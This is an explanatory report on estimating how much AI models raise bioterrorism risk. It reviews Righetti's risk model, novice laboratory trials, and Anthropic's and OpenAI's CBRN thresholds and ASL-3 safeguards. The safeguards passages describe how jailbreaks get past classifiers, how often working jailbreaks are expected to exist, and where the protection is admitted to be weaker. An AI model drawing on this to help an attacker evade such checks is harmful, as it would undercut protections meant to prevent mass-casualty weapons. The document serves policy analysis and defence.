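| Group | Able people, without AI | Releases per 10,000 years | Able people, with AI | Releases per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 19,500 | 58.5 | 39,000 | 117.0 |
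| Science graduates | 52,000 | 15.6 | 572,000 | 343.2 |
| Others | 26,000 | 2.6 | 520,000 | 104.0 |
| Total | 97,500 | 76.7 | 1,131,000 | 564.2 |

One release in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15 percent without AI and 1.13 percent with it. AI also shifts the likely attacker from people with biology doctorates, who account for three-quarters of releases without it, to science graduates, who account for three-fifths of releases with it.

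Righetti's full method draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies them, repeats this 100,000 times and reports the median:

| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Able people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

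The increase of 12,000 deaths a year comes to about $100 billion at the value that US agencies put on a life. If AI also helped to discover more dangerous viruses, the probability would reach 1.3 percent and the deaths 52,000. All these figures assume that developers add no safeguards. The death figures are probably too low to be called "expected deaths", which normally means an average, because a few catastrophic simulations would pull the average well above the median.

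Both probabilities lie well below the upper bound of about 6 percent a year that the historical record sets.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the simple multiplication above and makes Righetti's changes one at a time.

| Change from the case without AI | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Share who try doubles in the two less trained groups | 0.19% |
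| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.25% |
| Biology doctorates' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.27% |
| Science graduates' success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| All three rises in success | 0.68% |
| All of these changes | 1.13% |

Better laboratory success among science graduates triples the risk, the largest effect of any single change. The changes also reinforce each other. Doubling the share of people who try adds about 0.04 percentage points on its own, but about 0.45 points after the three rises in success, because many more people are then capable. Righetti's simulations show the same pattern. The toll stays below 10,000 deaths a year when only science graduates' success is raised to 10 percent, and below 33,000 when only the share who try is raised to one in a million, but it exceeds 100,000 when both are raised.

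The inputs rank differently when each one is varied across its own range of uncertainty, with the others held at their central values and AI left out of the model.

| Input | Probability at the low end | Probability at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| Could make a virus | 0.03% | 0.44% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.02% | 1.6% |
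| Release becomes an epidemic | 0.08% | 0.31% |

Intent has the largest effect on the probability, which differs a hundredfold between the low and high estimates of intent. The death toll of an epidemic doesn't affect the probability, but its range changes the expected deaths by another factor of a hundred. The uncertainty about intent is a problem for developers because their tests measure help with laboratory work and planning, not intent. Public records may not resolve it either. For one toxin, they imply about one attempt every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

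### The charge of false precision

Multiplying six guesses can produce a number that looks more exact than any of them. The estimate of 1.05 percent is given to three digits, but the top of its range is 85 times the bottom. Publishing the range only partly corrects this impression, because Righetti chose the spread of each input largely by judgement. The range therefore describes one analyst's uncertainty and does not account for routes to an attack that the model leaves out.

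Multiplying the success rates of stages as if they were independent can also underestimate how often attackers would succeed. Suppose a task has 14 steps and people fail each one 3 percent of the time. If the steps were independent, 0.97 to the power 14, or 65 percent, would finish. But someone who has managed ten steps is probably skilled, and is more likely than the average person to manage the eleventh, so the share who finish would be higher than 65 percent.

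Reviewers of an early draft raised this problem about laboratory and practical success, and Righetti responded by increasing the practical success rate of the less trained groups from about 20 percent, but the new rate is unclear. The explanation gives it as 50 percent, the detailed tables as 26 percent and the summary as 33 percent. The tables also describe the figure as the share of groups that would be caught or stopped, although it matches the success rates elsewhere in the text. Using 50 percent in the simple multiplication raises the probability with AI from 1.13 to 1.95 percent but hardly changes the probability without AI, which becomes 0.19 percent. The estimates are too uncertain for the digits after the decimal point to mean much.

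The sevenfold increase is more reliable than either the estimate with AI or the one without it. The chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths that follow are the same in both cases, so an error in them would not change the increase. The increase depends on how much AI is assumed to help each group and on how the groups compare in size, skill and intent.

Eleven reviewers, six of them specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), also made their own estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and their median toll from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. Among the specialists alone, the probability rose less, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. Some pairs of reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap. All eleven had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have drawn their estimates towards those in the draft.

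### Asking for the total, and starting from stories

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a larger group, who answered without seeing Righetti's figures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

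The survey thus gives a fivefold increase in risk, and Righetti's model gives a sevenfold one. The levels of risk are harder to compare. The survey question uses a minimum death toll ten times higher than the one in Righetti's definition of an epidemic, which should lower the estimate, but it covers states and large groups as well as lone attackers, which should raise it. The agreement is also weaker support than it seems, because Righetti worked on both studies and used the survey's answers as evidence for several of the model's inputs.

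Both studies begin with a scenario that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate from past events covers only the first kind. Their method is meant to move events out of the last kind, and it has three steps:

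1. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes, including what would cause them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each account is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures, and the process begins again.

The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme described a hypothetical radiological attack on Atlanta to insurers and asked them to estimate their losses, although no such attack had ever taken place.

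The arithmetic resembles the expected-harm relation. In the simplest version that Carpenter and colleagues describe, catastrophes occur at random at a steady average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total is the sum of the losses. Suppose the writers produce two accounts, and the underwriters give one a 1 in 500 chance a year and a cost of $50 billion, and the other a 1 in 10,000 chance a year and a cost of $2 trillion. Together the two accounts add $300 million to the expected yearly loss, which an estimate from history alone would leave out.

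Separating the writers from the underwriters helps because the person who invents a frightening story does not also decide how probable it is. Righetti both built the scenario and supplied the first set of numbers. But underwriters normally learn from claims, and nobody has filed one for an epidemic caused by a terrorist, so their estimates would be as hard to check as Righetti's. *Dark Speculation* offers a way to find more scenarios, while Righetti's model covers one in detail.

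### What a trial of 153 novices can rule out

One of Righetti's inputs can be measured directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, whereas Anthropic's trial concerned written plans. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together stand in for making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

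Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. One more success would have moved either group's rate by 1.3 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial cannot rule out a doubling.

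Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants based on expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, much higher than the rates they found. At the success rate they found without AI, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The result is more informative about Righetti's assumed gain of 10 percentage points. A standard confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. A true gain of 10 points would fit this result poorly, so the AI models of mid-2025 had probably not reached Righetti's threshold. Smaller gains remain possible, but they would raise the estimated yearly risk much less. If AI multiplied science graduates' chance of success by 2.6 and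 changed nothing else, the yearly probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent.

The comparison could err in either direction. The trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and letting people do the tasks separately. But it ended after eight weeks, whereas Righetti's threshold allows three months, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

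Other measurements from the trial are weak evidence of a modest benefit. On the task of growing human cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a calculation they devised after seeing the results. It suggests that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

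The outcome surprised the experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict it beforehand. The median forecast was 12 percent success without AI and 27 percent with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, at 30 and 40 percent, and the superforecasters' were closest, at 8 and 16 percent. The groups were small, but their errors are a reason to be cautious about the expert opinion in Righetti's model, much of which concerns the same kind of skill.

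Even so, the forecasters changed their view of the overall danger only slightly. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate, which includes laboratory accidents, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial with a fivefold gain, from 5 percent success without AI to 25 percent with it, the median rose to 0.7 percent, roughly double the original 0.3 percent.

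### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers who study biological weapons have long argued over whether written advice can replace practice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) say that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical work. They use the case to identify what a determined person needs for a technical project, and argue that a language model can put those things into words. After questioning three models from 2024, they concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

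Other scholars draw the opposite lesson from failed programmes. Righetti cites Ouagrham-Gormley, and Revill and Jefferson, who all wrote in 2014 that much of the necessary skill comes from long practice. Some of the knowledge is also never written down, or stays within one team. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and whose biological attempts failed before it turned to chemical weapons. If money, time and several committed members were not enough, a lone novice with good instructions seems unlikely to do better.

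Both sides are reasoning from past cases whose outcomes are known. One success shows that a determined person can learn difficult chemistry alone, but it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Making an explosive also takes different skills from making a virus. The failures are mostly decades old, and critics of the tacit-knowledge argument told Righetti that laboratory methods have since become simpler and that anyone can now find training material online.

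Righetti's figures on patience suggest how both could be right. If most of a novice's chance of success comes from working for many months, a rare, obsessive novice may succeed where nearly everyone else gives up. The need for tacit knowledge would then be a strong barrier to the average would-be attacker but a weak one to someone this persistent, and an eight-week trial with paid volunteers is unlikely to include such a person.

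The trial provides some evidence on the skills themselves. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on sterile technique and a practised eye, but more than half of those without AI managed it. On one of the tasks that most people failed, part of the problem was the models' written advice, which was often wrong in ways a novice could not recognise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so a novice can apparently learn some of this skill without a teacher present, though more easily by watching than by reading.

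## How a threat model set the tests and restrictions for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company calls these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and the baseline protections on its other models ASL-2. Anthropic published most of the reasoning that led from its threat model to the new restrictions, but not the source of the main numerical threshold.

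### The assumed attacker and harm

The assumed attacker is a person or small group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold at a model that can significantly help such people make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and use them. Anthropic called this threshold CBRN-3 at the time, and its successor, CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic chose this attacker because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much. Righetti estimates that science graduates outnumber people with biology doctorates by more than a hundred to one.

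The threat model assumes that the harm is a pandemic. According to Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist warned that current models might be able to help terrorists cause one. This focus departs from the record of past attacks, most of which were chemical. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic explains that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that biological materials and equipment have become easier to get. Anthropic later added that chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

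Anthropic also assumes that the project is long and difficult, often fails, and has at least one step where people tend to get stuck. It therefore tests whether a model can help with long tasks, and gives less weight to single answers. It measures uplift against what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2023.

### The planning trial

To test the planning stage, Anthropic gave people hired through two companies, SepalAI and Mercor, up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

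Anthropic reported the results in the Claude 4 system card, the technical document that accompanied the release. Each group had 8 to 10 participants.

| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Every participant made critical errors, meaning mistakes serious enough to make the plan fail, but those who used Opus 4 made substantially fewer than the control group. Anthropic contrasts these results with a similar experiment from 2023, which found no statistically significant difference between plans written with language models and plans written with the internet alone.

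The ratio of 2.53 is imprecise because the trial had so few people. The system card does not define its "±" figures. If they are standard deviations (the spread of individual scores around the average) and each group had nine people, the 95 percent range for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. Other readings of the "±" make the range wider. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it was too small to establish whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk.

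Measured uplift also depends on the grading. In February 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte updated its grading scheme, that figure became 1.53. If the new scheme explains most of the change, it changed the result by more than the gap between Opus 4's score and the limit.

Even so, few developers had comparable evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies. It lists this trial for Anthropic and no human uplift trials for the other six, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

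### Where the 2.8-times threshold came from

Anthropic set two thresholds for uplift in the trial. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and one of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The Claude 4 system card attributes both figures to "our threat analysis" and gives no calculation.

The February system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives slightly more detail. Anthropic explained there that the figures applied to a "real-world" trial and that it had carried them over to written plans. It also said that its best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift came from a probabilistic model, but it did not give the model's inputs.

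Anthropic described using the same figures for written plans as conservative. A written trial leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence, and AI probably helps less with those than with writing, so the real uplift should be smaller than the measured one. This is plausible, but the ratio of scores could also understate the uplift, because a score doesn't measure the chance of success. Suppose a project has five independent steps, and a person gets each one right half the time without AI and 80 percent of the time with it. A grader who marks each step would give average scores of 50 and 80 percent, a ratio of 1.6, but the chance of getting all five right would rise from 3 to 33 percent, about tenfold. The ratio of scores could also exaggerate the danger, because every plan in Anthropic's trial contained a critical error and presumably none would have worked as written.

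No result could have reached the upper mark of 5, because the control group averaged 25 percent and even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also had an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which probably means the average score of 80 percent that it had chosen in advance for the earlier model. The 2.8-times figure corresponds to a score of 70 percent, seven points above what Opus 4 users achieved.

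Neither system card cites data on past attacks to support these figures. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that nobody can yet quantify this risk with solid real-world statistics. The sources it names are mainly specialists at Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Attack data may have informed the figures through those specialists or through internal work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether 2.8 is a reasonable limit.

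A limit expressed as a ratio can't be interpreted without a base rate and a severity, because multiplying a tiny risk by 2.8 adds much less risk than multiplying a large one. In Righetti's model, for illustration, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 0.22 percent if AI multiplied laboratory success by 2.8 among science graduates and the less trained group and changed nothing else. It would rise to 0.30 percent if AI multiplied laboratory success by 5. Somebody would still have to decide how much of that increase was acceptable, which can't be determined from the past record.

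Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) briefly refers to both kinds of evidence. It describes past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists as rare and limited in casualties, cites Righetti's work for the preliminary finding that AI could make such attacks materially more likely, and uses the economic cost of COVID-19 to show how severe a pandemic can be. It also repeats the 2.8-times figure without a new derivation.

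### What the other tests covered

Planning is only part of the assumed attack, so Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 could help with other parts. In expert red teaming, where specialists take the attacker's role, Deloitte staff questioned the models for three days to find where advice might remove an obstacle. In the virology tasks, the models worked through long technical assignments themselves.

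| Test | Part of the threat model | Mark set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | A novice plans the whole project | 2.8 times or less is acceptable | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Expert red teaming | Advice removes obstacles along the way | Specialists' judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Virology task 1 | Help with long technical work | Below 0.5 is reassuring, above 0.8 indicates ASL-3 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
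| Virology task 2 | Help with long technical work | Same as task 1 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | The model replaces an expert's knowledge | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | The model replaces an expert's knowledge | Experts' average score | Above it | Above it |
| General laboratory questions | The model understands laboratory work | Human level on all four sets | Three of four | None |

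The results were mixed. Opus 4 crossed the upper mark on one virology task, and the specialists were more worried about it than about its predecessor. It beat the experts on one fewer weapons knowledge question than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The image questions no longer helped distinguish models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the experts' average. The specialists found that both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

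The virology scores probably overstate how useful the models would be to a novice. Both measures count the best of five attempts, but a novice may not recognise which attempt is right. Anthropic preferred average scores on a separate test of unusual biological knowledge because an attacker could not verify the answers.

Anthropic's thresholds also left the decision about Sonnet 4 partly to judgement. The model's two virology scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, a range that called for further evaluation under Anthropic's rules. The company kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because it did clearly worse than Opus 4 in the planning trial and with the specialists. The trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

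### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3 below the limit

Judged by the planning trial alone, Opus 4 would have been within the acceptable limit of 2.8. But Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, or else treat it as having crossed it.

Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4. The trial result was close to the limit, one virology score exceeded the mark for ASL-3, and Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in parts of the process. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. These findings did not prove that Opus 4 could guide a novice through a whole project, and Anthropic did not claim that it could. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the decision as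 "precautionary and provisional".

The decision also partly predates the Opus 4 results. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it saw a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. After that release, it decided to apply them to its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to improve them through use. The trial therefore gave Anthropic a reason not to relax a plan it had already made.

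Acting early had drawbacks, because classifiers require extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further study showed that the baseline was enough. Instead, it extended ASL-3 to every later model that it judges, from automated tests, to have similar or greater general ability. It now keeps the more expensive human trials for less capable models whose status is unclear. As a result, in February 2026 Anthropic was still using the Opus 4 planning trial, which had about ten people per group, as evidence in decisions about newer models.

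### How the length of the project shaped the safeguards

The specialists Anthropic consulted expected most of the danger to come from long projects with repeated requests for help. So Anthropic assumed that the attack would take weeks or months and that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions. This fits Righetti's finding that most of a science graduate's chance of success comes from working for at least six months.

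An attacker in this position needs dependable help. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, would have to work on nearly every question in the field, leave the answers accurate and remain usable for a long time. Anthropic therefore designed its safeguards to make jailbreaks of this sort rare and short-lived:

- Classifiers blocked a narrow range of information, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic did not design them to stop single facts that are already easy to find.
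- Outsiders could earn up to $26,000 for reporting a jailbreak that worked across the whole subject, and contractors watched public forums and black markets for others.
- When somebody found a weakness, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days.
- Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, after Anthropic had checked who they were and how they protected their information.
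- Tighter security protected the model's weights, because a thief with a private copy would have unlimited help that nobody monitored. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data were meant to make such a large file slow to steal.

Anthropic also used the material from an internal planning trial to test the new classifiers, which blocked either the request or the answer in every case.

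The repair times make sense only if attackers need help for a long time. Anthropic expected that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If the figure were one day in ten, an attacker who needed advice on 60 separate days would get it on only about six of them. But if one conversation were enough, the attacker would need only one day with a working jailbreak, and quick repairs would offer much less protection.

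Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a good plan from an AI model in a short time, then spend months carrying it out without further help. It had no confident view on how likely that was, and provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. It says the safeguards still reduce the risk substantially if short exchanges are enough, because the classifiers also try to block brief requests and most jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. But it says its protection against such threats is weaker, and that it is harder to be sure of the reduction in risk.

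The planning trial also provides evidence on this excluded case, because participants used the model for no more than two days. In that time Opus 4 raised the average score from 25 to 63 percent, so brief use can improve a plan substantially. Every plan still contained critical errors, which suggests that brief use of this model was not enough for a novice. A later model that helped people avoid those errors would undermine the assumption behind the safeguards. Anthropic committed to watch for changes in how long an attacker would need access to a model, and to investigate and correct any important change within 30 days.

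The company has since adjusted the safeguards. By February 2026 it had raised the top reward for a jailbreak to $45,000 and had begun exempting named individuals at large organisations instead of whole organisations. It had also scaled back a system that reviewed conversations after they took place, because the results were not useful enough to act on.

### Why test scores may not predict real attacks

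It is hard to judge from high scores on these tests how much a model would help someone carry out a project over months. Anthropic gives three reasons: it does not know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous work.

The historical record leaves much uncertainty about attackers, whose education is mostly unknown. Hired participants may also differ from attackers in motive and patience. An average score can also hide the high scorer who matters most. In the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees who used the model averaged 57 percent, but one scored 91 percent with a plan that still contained critical mistakes. The gap shows how much the result depends on who uses the model.

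In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people, some of whom had Claude while the rest had only the internet. Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, which it takes as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many people think. However, the procedures were basic, and eight people are too few to measure uplift. The larger trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question either.

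The use of stand-ins is the hardest of these problems to solve, because no responsible developer can ask people to make a real weapon. Harmless tasks can require similar skills, but a model that does well on each one separately may still fail to guide a novice through all the steps in order. Failure is easier to interpret than success, because a model that cannot manage a simplified task probably cannot manage the real one. Most of Anthropic's tests work this way, by showing that a model lacks an ability. A high score means the test cannot rule out the ability, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. Opus 4 was roughly in this position in May 2025. A year later, the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 described that model's help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons as limited, but Anthropic was still uncertain about that judgement.

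## Why OpenAI and Anthropic set radiological and nuclear weapons apart

The threshold that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Opus 4 covered all four CBRN weapon types. By February 2026 the company had narrowed its closest analysis to chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Both companies still forbid help with radiological and nuclear weapons, but neither now has a fixed capability threshold for them. The record of past attacks had little influence on either decision. OpenAI mainly cited the physical obstacles to making a nuclear weapon and the limits on what it could study, while Anthropic cited the kind of help AI gives.

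### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed four categories of risk to track: CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act and sustain itself with little human direction. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI described the list as the smallest set of warning signs that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It called the levels speculative and gave no general test for adding or removing a category.

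OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced such a test, which the company based partly on a similar policy by Meta. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI model to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model ends in severe harm.
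- **Net new:** nobody could already cause the same harm at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

Three capabilities met all of OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", for risks that do not meet all the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

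| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in scope | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm to or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or grave injury of thousands |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked, in a category of their own |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research category |
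| "High" level of help to a novice | Someone with basic training can create a CBRN threat | Someone with a basic technical background can create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Result of reaching "High" | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to medium | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |

The new definition of severe harm replaced "many" with "thousands", and no attack by a non-state group in the CBRN databases has killed thousands of people. The Tokyo subway attack would meet the definition only if thousands of its recorded injuries were grave. OpenAI says in a footnote on threat models that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

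Past attacks provide the baseline for OpenAI's "net new" criterion. If a group with money and trained members has already carried out a certain kind of chemical attack, a model that helps a similar group repeat it does not meet the criterion. A model that enabled one untrained person to carry out the same attack, or a group to do so at a tenth of the cost, would meet it. Applying the criterion therefore requires knowing who carried out past attacks and with what resources, but records often omit those details.

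### Why nuclear weapons left OpenAI's tracked list

OpenAI gave two reasons for the move. First, basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but building a working weapon requires a great deal of further expertise, much of it classified, as well as specialised equipment and the fissile material for a bomb's core. Second, OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

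OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria nuclear weapons failed. Their harm is plainly severe, and few harms are more instantaneous. They may have failed "measurable" because of secrecy, or "plausible" because of the physical barriers. If measurement was the main difficulty, OpenAI made the change because it could not build a test it trusted, which does not imply that it found the danger to be small.

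OpenAI was able to do some testing on o1, a model it released in 2024. It recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear questions. A senior member of its national security team had chosen them for their experience in government and industry. They learned the company's CBRN risk levels and then questioned a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse requests. Such sessions can show how well a model handles the subject in general. In an unclassified setting, however, testers cannot openly check its answers against classified facts, where dangerous errors or successes would be most informative.

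The new status changes how OpenAI handles nuclear and radiological risks. For a tracked category, OpenAI tests each major release and cannot release a model that reaches the "high" level without adequate safeguards. At the "critical" level, it must also stop development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient. For a research category, it develops threat models, works on better tests and periodically reviews the findings, after which an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, can recommend changes. For nuclear and radiological weapons, OpenAI's listed response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. No test result for these weapons automatically blocks a release, so the response to a sudden jump in ability would depend on the reviewers' judgement.

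OpenAI already recognized in 2023 that materials hold back some attackers more than others. It explained why helping novices would require "drastic action" and added that this was especially true of biological and chemical weapons, because their material requirements were less onerous. This difference affected only the emphasis within a single category at the time, but sixteen months later it helped determine which weapons had a threshold at all.

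### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union, again lists all four weapon types as one risk category. It also uses a much lower bar for harm: more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. A hypothetical radiological attack that killed 60 people and cost $5 billion would be severe under this document but far below the bar in the Preparedness Framework.

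Despite the lower bar, OpenAI has not set a radiological or nuclear threshold. The two upper tiers of the CBRN scale describe help with biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its earlier reasoning about fissile material and classified information. It says it will continue to research and develop radiological and nuclear threat models. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

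In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. It cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security during training, not nuclear or radiological weapons.

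OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds on 1 September. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes additional safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. The status OpenAI gave nuclear and radiological weapons in April 2025 therefore still seems to apply.

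### Anthropic's use of the attack record

Anthropic explained its own change in a footnote to the February 2026 Risk Report. It wrote that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, for which access to materials is a tighter limit. It therefore decided to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being".

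An appendix to the same report gives criteria for choosing which threats to analyse closely. They include:

- a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood
- a clear role for AI in creating risk beyond what other technologies and conditions create
- a check against history, which lowers the priority of attacks that have been rare or less damaging, unless Anthropic has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

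Anthropic puts biological weapons with pandemic potential first, even though chemical weapons have killed far more people in terrorist attacks. On that record alone, the check against history would put chemical weapons first, so Anthropic's ranking depends on the exception at the end of the third criterion. The company's reason is that AI could remove obstacles of knowledge, skill and automation in biology. The resulting harm could be catastrophic, and it would be attributable to AI because the attacker would have failed without it.

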